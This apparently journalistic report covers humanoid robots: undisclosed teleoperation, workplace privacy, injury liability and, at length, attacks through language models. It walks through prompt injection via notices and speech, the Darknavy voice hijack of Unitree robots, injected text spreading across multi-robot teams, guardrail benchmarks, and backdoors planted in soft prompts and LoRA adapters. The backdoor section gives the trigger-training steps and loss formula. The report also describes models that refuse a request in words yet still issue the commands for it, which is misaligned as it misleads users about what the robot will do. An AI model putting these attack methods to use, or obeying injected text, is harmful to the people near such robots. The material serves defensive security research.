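At an event in October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids poured drinks and chatted with guests while people controlled them remotely part of the time. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, did not mention this on stage, so the guests could not know that a person might be listening to them or that the robots were less capable than they seemed. In December 2025, another Tesla robot collapsed on camera, apparently because its operator had disconnected.

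Viewers can rarely tell from a maker's video whether a person is controlling the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten popular videos from six makers on 28 October. Three, all from the American company Figure, stated that the robot was acting autonomously, and one from AgiBot was partly labelled. Five gave no indication, and the site could not check the one from 1X. None stated when a person was steering. The sample is small, the site is little known, and a label doesn't prove what the robot did. Still, a company that had filmed an autonomous robot would have good reason to say so.

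1X compares well here because it told customers about the operators before taking their deposits. That disclosure is good evidence that operators exist and are part of the company's plan, but not that they see only what the company says they will see.

### When the employer owns the robot

1X sells NEO for personal, domestic use only, but its earlier robot, a wheeled humanoid called EVE, went to workplaces. EVE had paid trials at a Norwegian hospital and a Belgian organisation that cares for elderly people, and the American security company ADT agreed to take 140 of the robots. Segal reports that operators could steer EVE while the system learned, and that 1X trained its models on thousands of hours of data that EVE collected in homes and offices.

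Few humanoids do regular work so far. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand company LinkerBot, estimates that only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 installed worldwide in 2025 are working, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse robot Digit, had three robots at its main customer and earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026. Employers can therefore still set the rules before most of their staff encounter a humanoid.

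In a workplace, the employer approves the remote session, but the workers appear in it. European data-protection regulators generally doubt that employees can consent freely to their employer's monitoring, since a refusal may count against them. An employer there therefore usually needs one of the GDPR's other legal grounds, and has to tell staff what the robot records. In Germany, a works council has a say before the employer introduces equipment that can monitor staff.

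A robot that carries boxes can record how fast each nearby worker does their job, when they take breaks and whom they talk to. The maker doesn't need this information to train the robot to carry boxes, but the training video contains it anyway. An employer might want it for other reasons, and a promise to blur people in the operator's view doesn't limit what the employer keeps.

Operators may also see an employer's secrets, such as prototypes, customer lists on screens and the layout of a production line. Training on recorded sessions creates another risk, which blurring the images does not remove. If an operator teaches a robot an unusual way of assembling a part, and the maker uses the recording to improve the model it supplies to all its customers, a competitor's robots might learn the method too. The employer can try to prevent this with a contract that forbids the maker to train on its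 sessions, but it would have trouble proving a breach.

Visitors are harder to inform than staff, because they have no contract and may stay only ten minutes. The software company Cognite and its partner Aker Property put a QR code on the robots they demonstrate at events. The code links to Cognite's *Humanoid Robot Demonstration Privacy Notice*, which names both companies as responsible for the data and lists video, sound and heat signatures among the data collected. The companies say they blur faces in any recordings they keep and connect the robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network with no internet access.

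The isolated network is the best of these measures. It blocks both remote operators and the maker's cloud, and the company's network staff can verify it. It also blocks the remote help that 1X sells, so it suits demonstrations better than work in which the robot often gets stuck. The QR code works less well because the cameras may record visitors before they read anything. The notice also tells people to stay two metres away. A phone can typically read a code from about ten times the code's width, so the code would have to be about 20 centimetres wide to be read from that distance.

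### Operators in other countries

1X says its experts work in the United States, but lower wages abroad give robot makers a reason to hire there. Børnich's interviewer compared NEO with a New York business that had a cashier in the Philippines serve customers over Zoom.

If a European employer lets an operator abroad watch live video, this may count as sending personal data to that country, even if nobody there saves a copy. Workers who wanted to complain would have to deal with a company, and perhaps a subcontractor, under another legal system. The operator may also have little protection if the job involves watching something distressing.

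Distance also makes steering less precise. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, and Manila is about 11,200 kilometres from San Francisco, so a signal needs at least 0.11 seconds for the round trip. In that time, a NEO walking at its normal 1.4 metres a second covers 16 centimetres, and its hands, at their top listed speed of 8 metres a second, could move 90 centimetres. Real connections are slower because the video also passes through cameras, compression and relay servers. The robot therefore has to detect a collision and stop by itself. 1X says NEO's onboard computer handles safety-critical functions.

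### Who answers for an injury

Suppose a NEO falls on a visitor while an operator is helping it clear the table. If the operator steered badly, 1X would normally be responsible as the operator's employer. If the balance software failed, that would suggest a defective product, for which 1X could again be responsible. If the owner ignored a warning to keep people away, the visitor could have a claim against the owner. In a workplace, the employer also has a duty to keep staff safe, whoever supplied the operator.

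These causes are hard to separate because the operator and the robot share control. The operator decides where the hands should go while software keeps the body upright, so a fall may come from an impossible instruction or from the software's poor response to a reasonable one. 1X's own descriptions of the operator's role vary. On its product page, 1X says an expert can "remotely supervise" the robot, but in the Journal's test a person controlled every task.

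A recording of the session could show what happened. A system that saves images and movements for training already holds most of the evidence, but 1X controls access to it, and there may be none if the owner has refused data use. Makers can keep a more limited record instead. For example, the automatic reports that Boston Dynamics receives from its robot dog Spot include collisions and lost connections. With accurate times and a note of who had control, such reports would be enough to answer the first questions after an accident.

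1X's pre-order terms limit its total liability to the $200 deposit, even for negligence. An injured person might still recover more, because these terms cover only reserving a robot, and separate terms of sale will govern its purchase. The limit also applies only as far as the law allows, and courts often refuse to enforce such limits for serious injuries. A visitor who never signed anything would not normally have agreed to it. The terms of sale will matter more, especially if they make the owner responsible for whatever happens during a session the owner booked.

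### Being trusted and deserving trust

An informal poll suggests that public opinion on operators in the home is divided. TechRadar asked its nearly half a million WhatsApp followers about NEO and reported the answers in *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. Of the 870 who replied, 409 (47%) were unsure but thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome, and 340 (39%) called the idea awful and a total breach of privacy. Another 73 said it was what they had always dreamed of, and 48 were happy to let the robot train in their home.

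Fewer than one follower in 500 answered, and people who follow a technology magazine are not typical of the public. The question mentioned remote control but asked about a robot that learns from household data, and someone might accept one and reject the other. The most popular answer combined doubt about privacy with enthusiasm for the robot, so it measures neither well.

More than 10,000 people paid a deposit for a NEO, but the deposit was refundable and 1% of the price, and they paid it before they could see the terms of sale. This shows interest in the robot but does not establish that they would let a stranger control it in their bedrooms.

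People can also trust a robot too much, like the participants who plugged in a USB device when Pepper asked. A soft body and a friendly voice may also encourage too much trust, but people can't tell from either who can see the video. A maker deserves trust if it does what it promises when nobody is checking. Outsiders can judge that from independent audits, complete access records and how the company behaves after something goes wrong, and a customer survey can't replace any of these.

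A useful way to study trust would be to ask people what they think an operator can see, then show them what the operator actually sees. If they then became less trusting, their earlier trust would have rested on a misunderstanding.

The best argument for 1X is that households already let in strangers, such as cleaners, electricians and plumbers, who see the letters on the table and the medicine in the bathroom. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* calls remote operation of a home robot eerie, but the operator is in some ways less of a risk than these visitors. A cleaner with a key can come back at any time, while a NEO operator should be able to connect only when the owner agrees, and can't pocket a ring. The operator's employer can also supervise every session, which few cleaning companies could do in a customer's home.

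A remote operator is fairly comparable to a visiting plumber when the operator gives an hour of live help with the owner in the room. The comparison is much weaker once the company keeps the video. Plumbers don't normally film their visits, and a recording may still exist after the customer has cancelled the subscription and the operator has left the company. Customers can also see a plumber's face and watch what they do, but they can't see a remote operator who is watching them.

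A supervised human operator may also be safer than a robot that fails unpredictably. This is plausible for unfamiliar chores, where the operator can recognise a glass door or a sleeping cat that the software has misread. However, NEO nearly fell at the dishwasher while a person was controlling it, and the Tesla robot seems to have collapsed because its operator left. A proper comparison would require makers to publish falls and injuries per hour for both operator-controlled and autonomous work, along with the tasks involved, because operators will get the difficult ones.

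## Attacks through the language model

Someone who attacks a robot through its language model may only need to be within earshot, while an operator at 1X needs an account, a headset and the owner's approval to steer a NEO. In late 2025, researchers from Darknavy, the security firm that also hijacked the G1's radio controller, took full control of a Unitree humanoid by talking to it.

### Why a model can mistake information for an order

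Programmers usually keep instructions separate from data. The UniPwn attack worked because a Unitree set-up script ran a Wi-Fi name as an instruction. The standard fix is to have the program treat the name as plain text, whatever it contains. Nobody has found an equally reliable fix for language models. The manufacturer's rules, the owner's request and a description of the room all reach the model in the same form, and nothing in that input reliably marks which instructions the model should follow.

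Suppose an owner asks for a cup, and the robot's camera picks up a note lying beside it. The words on the note join the owner's request in the model's input, and the model may act on both. Such text can come from several places:

- speech from anyone near the microphones, or from a loudspeaker
- signs, labels and notes that the camera can read
- documents the robot looks up, and its own stored memory
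- messages from other robots, or a memory that several robots share

UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) reports that text placed in the surroundings can take over the decisions of cars, robots and drones that use cameras, without anyone breaking into their software. The survey *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, called CHAI, which adjusts the lettering, angle and colour of a sign until a drone or self-driving car follows the sign instead of its original instructions.

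Vision-language-action models have a similar weakness that is harder to spot. Ma and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless strings of characters caused chaotic movement, and others in which altered images made a robot freeze. A filter that searches for suspicious sentences would probably miss both.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaking and harmful movement

In prompt injection, a model wrongly treats text, speech or an image as an instruction. Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its safety rules, for instance by presenting a dangerous request as part of a story. A sign that sends a delivery robot to the wrong room is prompt injection but not jailbreaking, because no safety rule forbids going to that room. An owner can jailbreak their own robot by persuading it to do something dangerous. Many attacks combine the two, and the abstract of Darknavy's talk, published by CCC, uses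 both terms for the same attack.

A jailbroken chatbot produces harmful text. To produce a harmful movement, the model also has to issue a command that the robot's software accepts, and the robot has to be physically able to carry it out. Many attacks that work on chatbots therefore fail on robots.

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in conversation may still act on them. Ma and colleagues describe research in which models refused a request in words but issued the commands for it anyway. A normally harmless command, such as "Switch on the hob", can also be dangerous in some settings, for example when someone has left a towel on the hob.

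*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey et al., 2024) presented RoboPAIR, an early demonstration of an attack through the language model. RoboPAIR automatically rewrote harmful requests until a language model accepted them, and some of the rewritten requests also worked on a Unitree Go2 robot dog.

### Darknavy's voice attack on Unitree robots

In autumn 2025, Darknavy's Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai demonstrated an attack at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. According to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), they spoke to a Unitree humanoid that costs about 100,000 yuan ($14,200) and exploited a flaw in its AI agent, the program that lets a language model use other software. They then used that robot to compromise a second one in under three minutes and had a robot punch a mannequin.

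The second robot was offline, but the hijacked robot reached it over short-range wireless, according to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*. Disconnecting a robot from the internet did not protect it from a hijacked robot nearby. Like Laflamme's test with two G1s the following year, this showed an attack passing from one robot to another, not a worm that keeps spreading.

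The team gave more technical detail at the 39C3 congress in Hamburg that December. According to CCC, a single spoken or typed sentence was enough to make the agent run system commands with root access. Because the sentence could be typed, the team could combine this attack with the flaw in Unitree's cloud and attack a robot remotely.

The researchers used the language model only to gain access, and did the rest with ordinary software. They took over the second robot at GEEKCon by radio, and the punches shown in Hamburg came from motion software that the team had altered. heise online reports that the alteration took two weeks because Unitree had hidden the program's logic behind a layer of about 80 custom instructions. The punches did not depend on the model accepting a violent request, so training it to refuse such requests would not have prevented them.

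Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, describes a hacking demonstration for a reporter from the Chinese business news service Yicai. After about a minute, the light on a Unitree humanoid's head turned from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. This is good evidence that a takeover can be quick and physically dangerous, but Qiao does not say whether the robot was hacked by voice or by another route.

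All the public evidence for the voice attack comes from one team and one maker's robots. The team has not published how often the sentence works, or whether it works in a noisy room or after a model update. Even a low success rate would offer little protection, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works.

Unitree's design error was to give the agent far more power than it needed. A robot's voice assistant needs only a short list of actions, such as walking to a place, waving, answering a question and stopping, but Unitree's agent could run any command on the computer as administrator. If Unitree had limited the agent to a fixed list, the same sentence might have made the robot walk or wave at the wrong moment, but it could not have given an attacker access to the camera or replaced the motion software.

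Unitree had made the same mistake with the programs behind UniPwn and UniBLEed. It could limit the agent's powers now, without waiting for language models to improve. This would not stop prompt injection, and an intruder who can only make a robot walk can still make it walk into someone.

### When one model directs several robots

Text seen by one robot can also affect others if the same language model directs them all. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) ran 252 trials in a simulated kitchen. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, directed one, two or three robots in everyday jobs such as putting bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The attacker wanted them to break a mug and an egg, or to put a knife in the microwave.

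The attack text arrived either with the task or among a robot's observations, as if the robot had read a notice on the wall. When the text was a bare order, the robots completed an average of 50% of the attacker's steps if it came with the task and 20% if it came from a notice. For three of the four more elaborate wordings, the gap was ten percentage points or less. Notices worked much less well when the attacker wanted something complicated. The robots completed 15% of the steps in the knife task, against 63% for breaking the mug and egg.

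In 80 trials with a single robot, it finished its job and resisted the attack only six times. Without an attack, it finished 70% of the time, so some of these failures had other causes. In ten trials, the robot completed both its own job and the attacker's. A monitoring program that only checked whether the food was in the fridge would have reported those trials as successes.

#### How the attack spread

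In a test with two robots, the researchers showed the notice only to the first. The second robot still carried out at least part of the attack in all five trials, and in three out of five when the researchers repeated the test. With three robots, each of the two that had not seen the notice joined in 60% of the time. Nagaraja and colleagues conclude that each robot is less at risk in a larger team, but the repeat with two robots also gave 60%, so there are too few trials to tell.

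At GEEKCon one robot attacked another, but here the model chose the next action for every robot in a single step, so a notice seen by one robot was part of the input when it chose for the rest. The model often assigned the damaging actions to the other robot, which had not seen the notice. That robot attempted the attacker's actions an average of 2.0 times per trial, compared with 0.6 for the robot that had seen the notice. So an investigator who examined only the robot that broke the mug would find nothing wrong with what it had seen.

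A notice shown to the last robot in the model's list never affected the robots before it. A language model processes its whole input before it writes an answer, so the researchers' explanation, that the model had already chosen the earlier robots' actions when it reached the notice, cannot be right.

A simpler explanation may be that the model tended to give extra jobs to robots later in the list. In their own figures, the second robot made three times as many attempts as the first even when both saw the notice. They recommend putting robots that handle untrusted text last, but this might not work with a model that assigns jobs differently.

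#### Separating the robots

As a defence, the researchers had the model choose each robot's actions separately, using only that robot's observations. The attack then failed to spread in all five trials with two robots and all five with three, although the robot that saw the notice still followed it. If the true rate of spread had still been 60%, there would have been only a 1% chance of seeing no spread in five trials, so the separation probably helped.

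The robots still shared a memory, and the researchers wrote a new attack text to exploit it. The false information entered the memory in all five trials. In four of them, the second robot cited it as a reason for its actions, and in one, that robot broke the egg. Defenders could treat a robot's reference to a danger it has never observed as a possible sign of compromise. In some trials, this sign appeared up to 20 steps before any harmful action.

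These rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve with a printed notice, because the researchers put the text directly into the model's input, so no camera had to read it, and the system had no safety filter.

### Guardrails that look for danger

A guardrail is a separate program that inspects the requests a robot receives, its plans or its actions, and blocks the dangerous ones. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guardrails in the same kind of household simulator, using 300 dangerous requests, disguised by five published attack methods, and 300 safe ones.

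The results below are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Without a guardrail, 47.7% of the disguised requests caused the harm the attacker wanted. The guardrails ranked in the same order with DeepSeek-V3.2, a newer Chinese model.

| Guardrail and what it checks | Intervened in attacks | Wrongly stopped safe requests | Attacks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.7% |
| AgentSpec, each action against fixed rules | 19.5% | 3.4% | 35.6% |
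| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text of the request | 60.0% | 2.7% | 20.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text of the request and camera image | 45.5% | 1.7% | 28.6% |
| EMBGuard, text of the plan | 62.0% | 31.1% | 19.6% |
| RoboSafe, each action with a language model's help | 92.8% | 91.0% | 5.8% |

RoboSafe let through the least harm, and Wang and colleagues describe it as the strongest defence but practically unusable. Calling it the strongest is generous, because it stopped safe requests almost as often as attacks. A program that blocked 91% of all requests at random would let through about 4.3% harm (47.7% × 0.09), slightly less than RoboSafe did. This comparison is rough, since RoboSafe can also correct an action and let the robot continue, but most of its apparent strength comes from stopping nearly all requests.

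The version of Llama Guard that reads only the request is the best compromise in the table. It allowed less harm and raised fewer false alarms than AgentSpec. An owner who makes 40 safe requests a day would have about one wrongly stopped, compared with 36 under RoboSafe. But one attack in five still caused harm. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried three times would succeed at least once about half the time.

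Adding the camera image made both Llama Guard and EMBGuard worse at catching attacks. The researchers suggest that an ordinary-looking kitchen makes a dangerous request seem safer. This is plausible because the image also reduced false alarms, which would happen if it made a guardrail more lenient in general. An image should help when the danger is in the room, such as a towel on the hob, but these attacks were in the wording of the request.

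Some guardrails are also slow. RoboSafe added almost 23 seconds of checking to a typical safe task, and MADRA, in which several language models debate each request, added nearly ten. AgentSpec's fixed rules added almost no time. A check on the request can finish before the robot moves, but a check on each action may interrupt the robot partway through a task, for example while it is holding a knife.

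### A separate check on the robot's authority

A guardrail that checks for danger would let a delivery robot take medicine to the wrong ward, because the trip itself is not dangerous. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, propose adding a second check between the language model and the motors to verify that the owner authorised the action. In their main example, a hospital robot has to bring a package to Nurse Station 101, but its camera picks up a notice redirecting deliveries to Station 103. Even if the notice is true, it has no authority to change the robot's destination.

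Before the robot starts, AuthGuard-R turns the operator's request into a precise list of permissions, called a mission. The operator confirms it and signs it digitally, so that any later change is detectable. The model can then propose whatever it likes, but an ordinary program with fixed rules checks each action for the following:

- The signature is valid, and the mission has not expired or already been completed.
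- The mission is for this robot and not another one.
- The type of action, the object, the places and the tools are on the list, and limits such as speed are respected.
- Protected details, such as the destination, come from the operator and not from a sign, a voice in the corridor or the model itself.
- A second person has approved any action that the hospital considers high-risk.

A separate safety check then looks for danger, and the robot moves only if both checks pass:

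Exec(s, a, t) = G<sub>A</sub>(s, a, t) ∧ G<sub>S</sub>(s, a)

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* is the proposed action, and *t* is the time. G<sub>A</sub> is the authority check, G<sub>S</sub> is the safety check, and the symbol between them means "and".

#### How well it worked

Chepuri and Srivastava tried 240 times to change a mission through injected text, testing two language models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, followed the injection in 23 of 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, in 86 of 120. AuthGuard-R blocked all 109 of the resulting actions. Choosing a more resistant model helped but was not enough, since even Claude picked up the wrong object in all ten trials of one type of attack.

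The researchers counted an attack as successful when the model's action departed from the signed mission, and AuthGuard-R blocks such actions. Its perfect score therefore shows that the program applies its rules correctly, but almost any correct version would score 100%. The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. All seven legitimate actions in a separate test passed, but with so few, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 35%.

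During development, the researchers forgot to specify in the mission that the robot should return to base only when its battery was low. AuthGuard-R let an injected return to base through because the mission allowed it. After the researchers added the condition, AuthGuard-R blocked the action.

Other errors would have a similar effect. If the robot's navigation confuses two rooms, AuthGuard-R can approve the right action in the wrong place. The program that translates the model's answer into a standard form can also misread it. The researchers acknowledge these limits and have not yet tested AuthGuard-R in a full robot simulator or on a real robot.

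Signed missions suit a hospital, where deliveries follow a pattern and staff already confirm them on a screen. They suit a home less well, because someone who asks for a cup, then a towel, then help with the door will not want to confirm three sets of permissions. An owner could sign one broad mission covering all household chores, but the broader the mission, the more an injected instruction can do within its permissions.

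Every command to the motors also has to pass through AuthGuard-R. On a G1, an intruder who got in through Bluetooth could bypass this check by sending messages straight to the motion service. The researchers' proofs assume that nobody can do this.

### The model or the software around it?

Researchers disagree about whether the language model or the ordinary software around it is the main weakness. The strongest case against ordinary software comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, who examined the Go2 robot dog and reported ten flaws. Only one concerned the language model:

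- Five were in the wireless set-up and network connections: a Bluetooth key shared by all units, a predictable login message, exposed Wi-Fi passwords, an app that did not verify the server's identity, and a weak default password.
- One was in the language model, which refused inappropriate requests in English but answered similar ones in Chinese with insults and role-play.
- One was in the phone app, which passed on movement commands from any other app on the same phone.
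- Two were in the cloud's record of who owns each robot, and could let a stranger claim a robot or remove its owner.
- One was a USB connection through which anyone with physical access could copy or replace the robot's software.

They conclude that the main risks come from the infrastructure around the model, and that even a perfectly behaved model could not make up for them. The second point is clearly right, since an attacker with full control of the robot's computer does not need to manipulate the model.

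The nine-to-one count is weaker evidence for the first point because the team mostly used methods that find ordinary flaws, such as recording radio traffic and taking the phone app apart, and tested the model only with prompts in different languages. They also did not show that the Chinese replies led to any dangerous movement. They call all ten flaws previously undocumented, but the shared Bluetooth key and the fixed login message appear to be the ones that UniPwn's discoverers had published that September.

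Other evidence supports the same conclusion, however. UniPwn, UniBLEed, the hijacked radio controller and the tunnel in the Go1 all gave outsiders access to Unitree robots without fooling a language model. Darknavy's Xiao Xuangan told Qiao that his team took an hour to gain control of a four-legged robot from another Chinese company, Deep Robotics, while testing its low-level security. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer, blames remote login and other developer functions that robot makers leave switched on but carmakers usually disable before sale.

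Four of the Go2 study's researchers argue in Ma and colleagues' survey of February 2026 that neither explanation is sufficient. In their view, many failures come from the mismatch between language and the physical world. A robot told to grasp a fragile glass quickly can interpret the request correctly and still break the glass. A push that is harmless in the middle of a table is dangerous at its edge. Small errors in what the robot sees can grow as it plans and moves, and a series of individually safe steps can end in an accident.

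A serious objection to AuthGuard-R is that it may miss hazards that arise from a combination of actions. Chepuri and Srivastava prove that every sequence of actions their system allows is safe, but they define a safe sequence as one in which each action is safe when the robot takes it. A robot that moves a pan, then moves a towel, and then switches on the hob could pass every check if the safety program considers only one step at a time. A program that also tracks where the robot has put things could catch this, but only if someone had thought of the hazard in advance.

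The survey is more convincing about accidents than about attacks, because most of its examples need no attacker. Xu told Qiao about an out-of-control robot that hurt an employee's foot and a four-legged robot that ran into children at a Beijing conference in August 2025. As reported, neither case involved a hacker. On remote access, the survey mainly explains why an intruder's harmless-looking command can have serious results.

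On present evidence, ordinary software flaws are a larger weakness in Unitree's robots than attacks through the language model. Even in Darknavy's voice attack, excessive permissions were what allowed the attackers to hijack the robot after fooling the model. This could change as makers fix ordinary flaws and give their agents more to do, because one update can permanently fix an ordinary flaw, but prompt injection has no complete fix. A short list of permitted actions is good protection for a robot that waves at visitors, but much weaker protection for one whose job includes unlocking the front door.

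## Shared models, software and parts

Unitree's decisions about what its voice agent may do apply to every robot that runs the agent. Thousands of robots run identical copies of most of a humanoid's software, and competitors' robots use some of the same programs, models and chips. A flaw in a shared part, or a repair to it, can affect many robots at once.

### What robots have in common

One language model on the internet can serve robots from many makers. The G1 uses ChatGPT, and the Eiliko toy uses Alibaba's Qwen.

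Makers can also adapt a vision-language-action model that another company has trained. NVIDIA publishes one called GR00T, which works with robots of different shapes. Google DeepMind introduced its own, Gemini Robotics, in March 2025 with the humanoid maker Apptronik as a partner.

Many developers get such models through LeRobot, a free toolkit from the AI company Hugging Face. *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) announces ten new models, eight that control movement and two that judge whether a robot has succeeded. At least five of the ten, including the latest version of NVIDIA's GR00T, are built on versions of Alibaba's Qwen. A buyer who chose NVIDIA's model to avoid depending on a Chinese company would therefore still depend partly on Alibaba's work. This dependence is not evidence of tampering, and a flaw in one version of Qwen may not exist in the others.

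LeRobot also works with the G1, and Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes two walking controllers to choose from, one of them from the GR00T project. The company OpenMind wants to share even more of the control stack. The Robot Report's *OpenMind launches OM1 Beta open-source, robot-agnostic operating system* (2025) describes its software, which is meant to run on robots from different makers.

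Unitree's robots exchange messages through Cyclone DDS, an open-source implementation of the DDS standard. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-27509* attributes the Go2's messaging flaw to missing authentication on the robot, not to an error in Cyclone DDS. Other robots that use Cyclone DDS therefore do not necessarily have the same flaw.

UniPwn affects both Unitree's robot dogs and its humanoids because they share a codebase. According to NVD, that codebase derives from MIT Cheetah, which MIT wrote for a four-legged research robot.

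Chips are the hardest shared part to inspect. Robot makers usually buy Wi-Fi and Bluetooth modules with ready-made firmware. In 2020, researchers in Singapore published SweynTooth, a family of Bluetooth flaws in chips from seven suppliers. Those chips were used in products including fitness trackers and medical devices. The known Bluetooth flaws in Unitree's robots are in Unitree's own programs, which the company can update. A hardware fault, like the one in the G1's handheld controller, may last as long as the robot. Limits on foreign parts can change who supplies a module, but the robot's maker would still depend on firmware it did not write.

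### Flaws in LeRobot and GR00T

A large model often runs on a separate computer with a powerful graphics chip. The robot sends camera images to that computer, which sends back movement commands. In LeRobot, this connection had no encryption or login. The software also unpacked incoming data with pickle, a Python format that can run instructions hidden in the data.

According to The Hacker News (2026), an attacker who could reach the computer over a network could take it over, steal or corrupt its models and affect the robots connected to it. The flaw has a severity of 9.3 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) adds that the program on the robot's side has the same weakness, so an attacker could probably use a hijacked computer to attack the robots that rely on it.

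Hugging Face knew that the pickle format was dangerous and had created a safer one, Safetensors, to replace it. Valentin Lobstein of the security firm VulnCheck, who made the flaw public in April 2026, found comments in LeRobot's code that silenced an automatic security warning about it. Another researcher had already reported the flaw in December 2025. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, said LeRobot had mainly been a research tool, so the security of robots in regular use "hasn't been a strong focus until now".

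The team planned to include a fix in version 0.6.0, which came out on 7 July, but Hugging Face's announcement does not mention the flaw. NVD lists versions up to 0.5.1 as vulnerable, but it set that limit in April, before that release, so the entry does not show that 0.6.0 is safe.

NVIDIA made a similar mistake in GR00T's software. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw that could let outside data run as a program with root access. On the same day, its *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T secure_server Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) reported a way around the login. NVIDIA repaired both. One day later, someone reported another bypass in the same function. Zero Day Initiative published it that December under the same title, along with a second repair, so the first repair was probably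 incomplete.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33183* (2025) records another GR00T flaw, with a severity of 7.8. NVIDIA has also patched a critical flaw in Isaac Lab, its software for training robots, and heise online's *Security gaps* reported no sign of attacks. All these flaws are in the ordinary software around the models. A maker that ran GR00T entirely inside the robot and accepted no outside connections would probably avoid the network attacks.

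### Backdoors in a model

A model backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. Unlike prompt injection, which works on an untampered model, a backdoor requires influence over the training. Engineers can't find a backdoor by reading the program, because the behaviour is spread across the numbers the model learned.

Many robot companies are exposed because they don't train their own language models. They may use one that a third party has adapted for kitchens or warehouses, as Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University explains in Patel (2026), *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*.

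#### MuTRAP

Rakin's group demonstrated such an attack in a paper accepted for IROS 2026, a leading robotics conference. In the arrangement that Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, studied, many robots share one language model on a central server. To adapt it to a kitchen, a developer trains a "soft prompt", a short block of numbers that the robot sends ahead of each request. The attack changes only this block:

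1. The attacker supplies training examples to the robot company, or does the training for it.
2. Some examples contain a trigger word and a harmful plan in place of the correct one.
3. Training adjusts the soft prompt until the model produces the harmful plan when the trigger is present and a normal plan otherwise.
4. Later, someone includes the trigger in a request to the robot.

The training makes the following total error as small as possible:

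E[L(F(P ⊕ x), y)] + E[L(F(P ⊕ x ⊕ τ), y*)]

*P* is the soft prompt, *x* is the request, τ is the trigger and F is the central model, which stays unchanged. The correct plan is *y*, the attacker's plan is *y\**, L measures how far the model's answer is from the intended one, E is the average over the examples, and ⊕ joins two pieces of input. The first half of the formula keeps the robot useful while the second half plants the backdoor.

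The researchers tested seven openly available models, and the triggers produced 97.3% to 100% of the harmful steps. A plan with two of three harmful steps counts as two thirds in this score, but for a three-step attack, an average of 97.3% still means that at least 92% of the plans contained every step.

A buyer who tried out the robot would have little reason to suspect a backdoor. Without a trigger, 99.4% to 100% of the plans were free of harmful steps. The researchers also tested five of the models on six chores in a household simulator, and average success rose by 1.9 to 7.1 percentage points after the attack. Results for single chores varied far more. One model's success at petting a cat fell from 74% to 37%, and another's at watching television rose from 5% to 51%. Changes that large in both directions look more like chance differences between training runs than an effect of the backdoor.

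Ordinary words can also expose a backdoor by setting it off. With 20 triggers chosen by hand, other words activated the backdoor up to 40.3% of the time. A method that selected the triggers mathematically reduced this to 1.6%, but the researchers tested it only on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model.

The physical demonstration used one Universal Robots arm on a wheeled base, with a toy knife and a toy hand. When a request to serve an apple included the trigger, the arm made a cutting motion on the toy hand. This shows that a real robot can carry out such a plan, but the researchers give no success rate for the demonstration. They also used text rather than speech, and speech recognition might transcribe a made-up trigger word incorrectly.

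#### Backdoors that match the robot's commands

In *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) of Purdue University hid a backdoor in a LoRA adapter, a small file that adjusts a model for a particular job. Developers often share these files online. The researchers trained their adapter on about 500 normal examples and 300 poisoned ones, with an ordinary two-word phrase as the trigger. An owner might say such a phrase without realizing it is a trigger, so the attacker would not have to be present.

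The first version of the backdoor failed. It made the model write a wrong instruction in words, but when the robot's software then prompted the model to turn the request into a command, the model produced the command the user had wanted. The backdoor worked reliably only when the researchers trained the model to produce the wrong command directly. An attacker therefore needs to know a robot's command format, which is easier to learn when many robots use the same public standards.

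| | MuTRAP | Xie and Wei-Kocsis |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | Soft prompt | LoRA adapter |
| Access needed in training | The examples, or the training itself | The training, then a company that installs the file |
| Success with the trigger | 97–100% of harmful steps | 83% of commands |
| Without the trigger | 99–100% of plans free of harmful steps | Over 93% of commands correct |
| Physical test | One arm with a toy hand | A small robot car |

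In a simulator, the system followed nearly 100% of commands correctly before the attack, so careful testing might reveal a drop of several percentage points. As a defence, the researchers had a second language model compare each command with the user's request. The attack's success rate fell from 83% to about 20%, but the response time grew from under one second to eight or nine seconds. Stop commands would need to bypass this check, because a NEO walking at its normal speed would otherwise cover 11 to 13 metres before it reacted.

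Neither experiment used a humanoid, and both tested attacks on language models that plan or choose commands. Vision-language-action models can have backdoors too. *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks*, published by VicOne, which sells security for vehicles and robots, cites research in which everyday objects such as a coffee mug triggered a backdoor up to 97% of the time. It also cites a study in which a backdoor remained after further training, so a maker that adapts a poisoned model may not remove the backdoor.

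#### PROTEA

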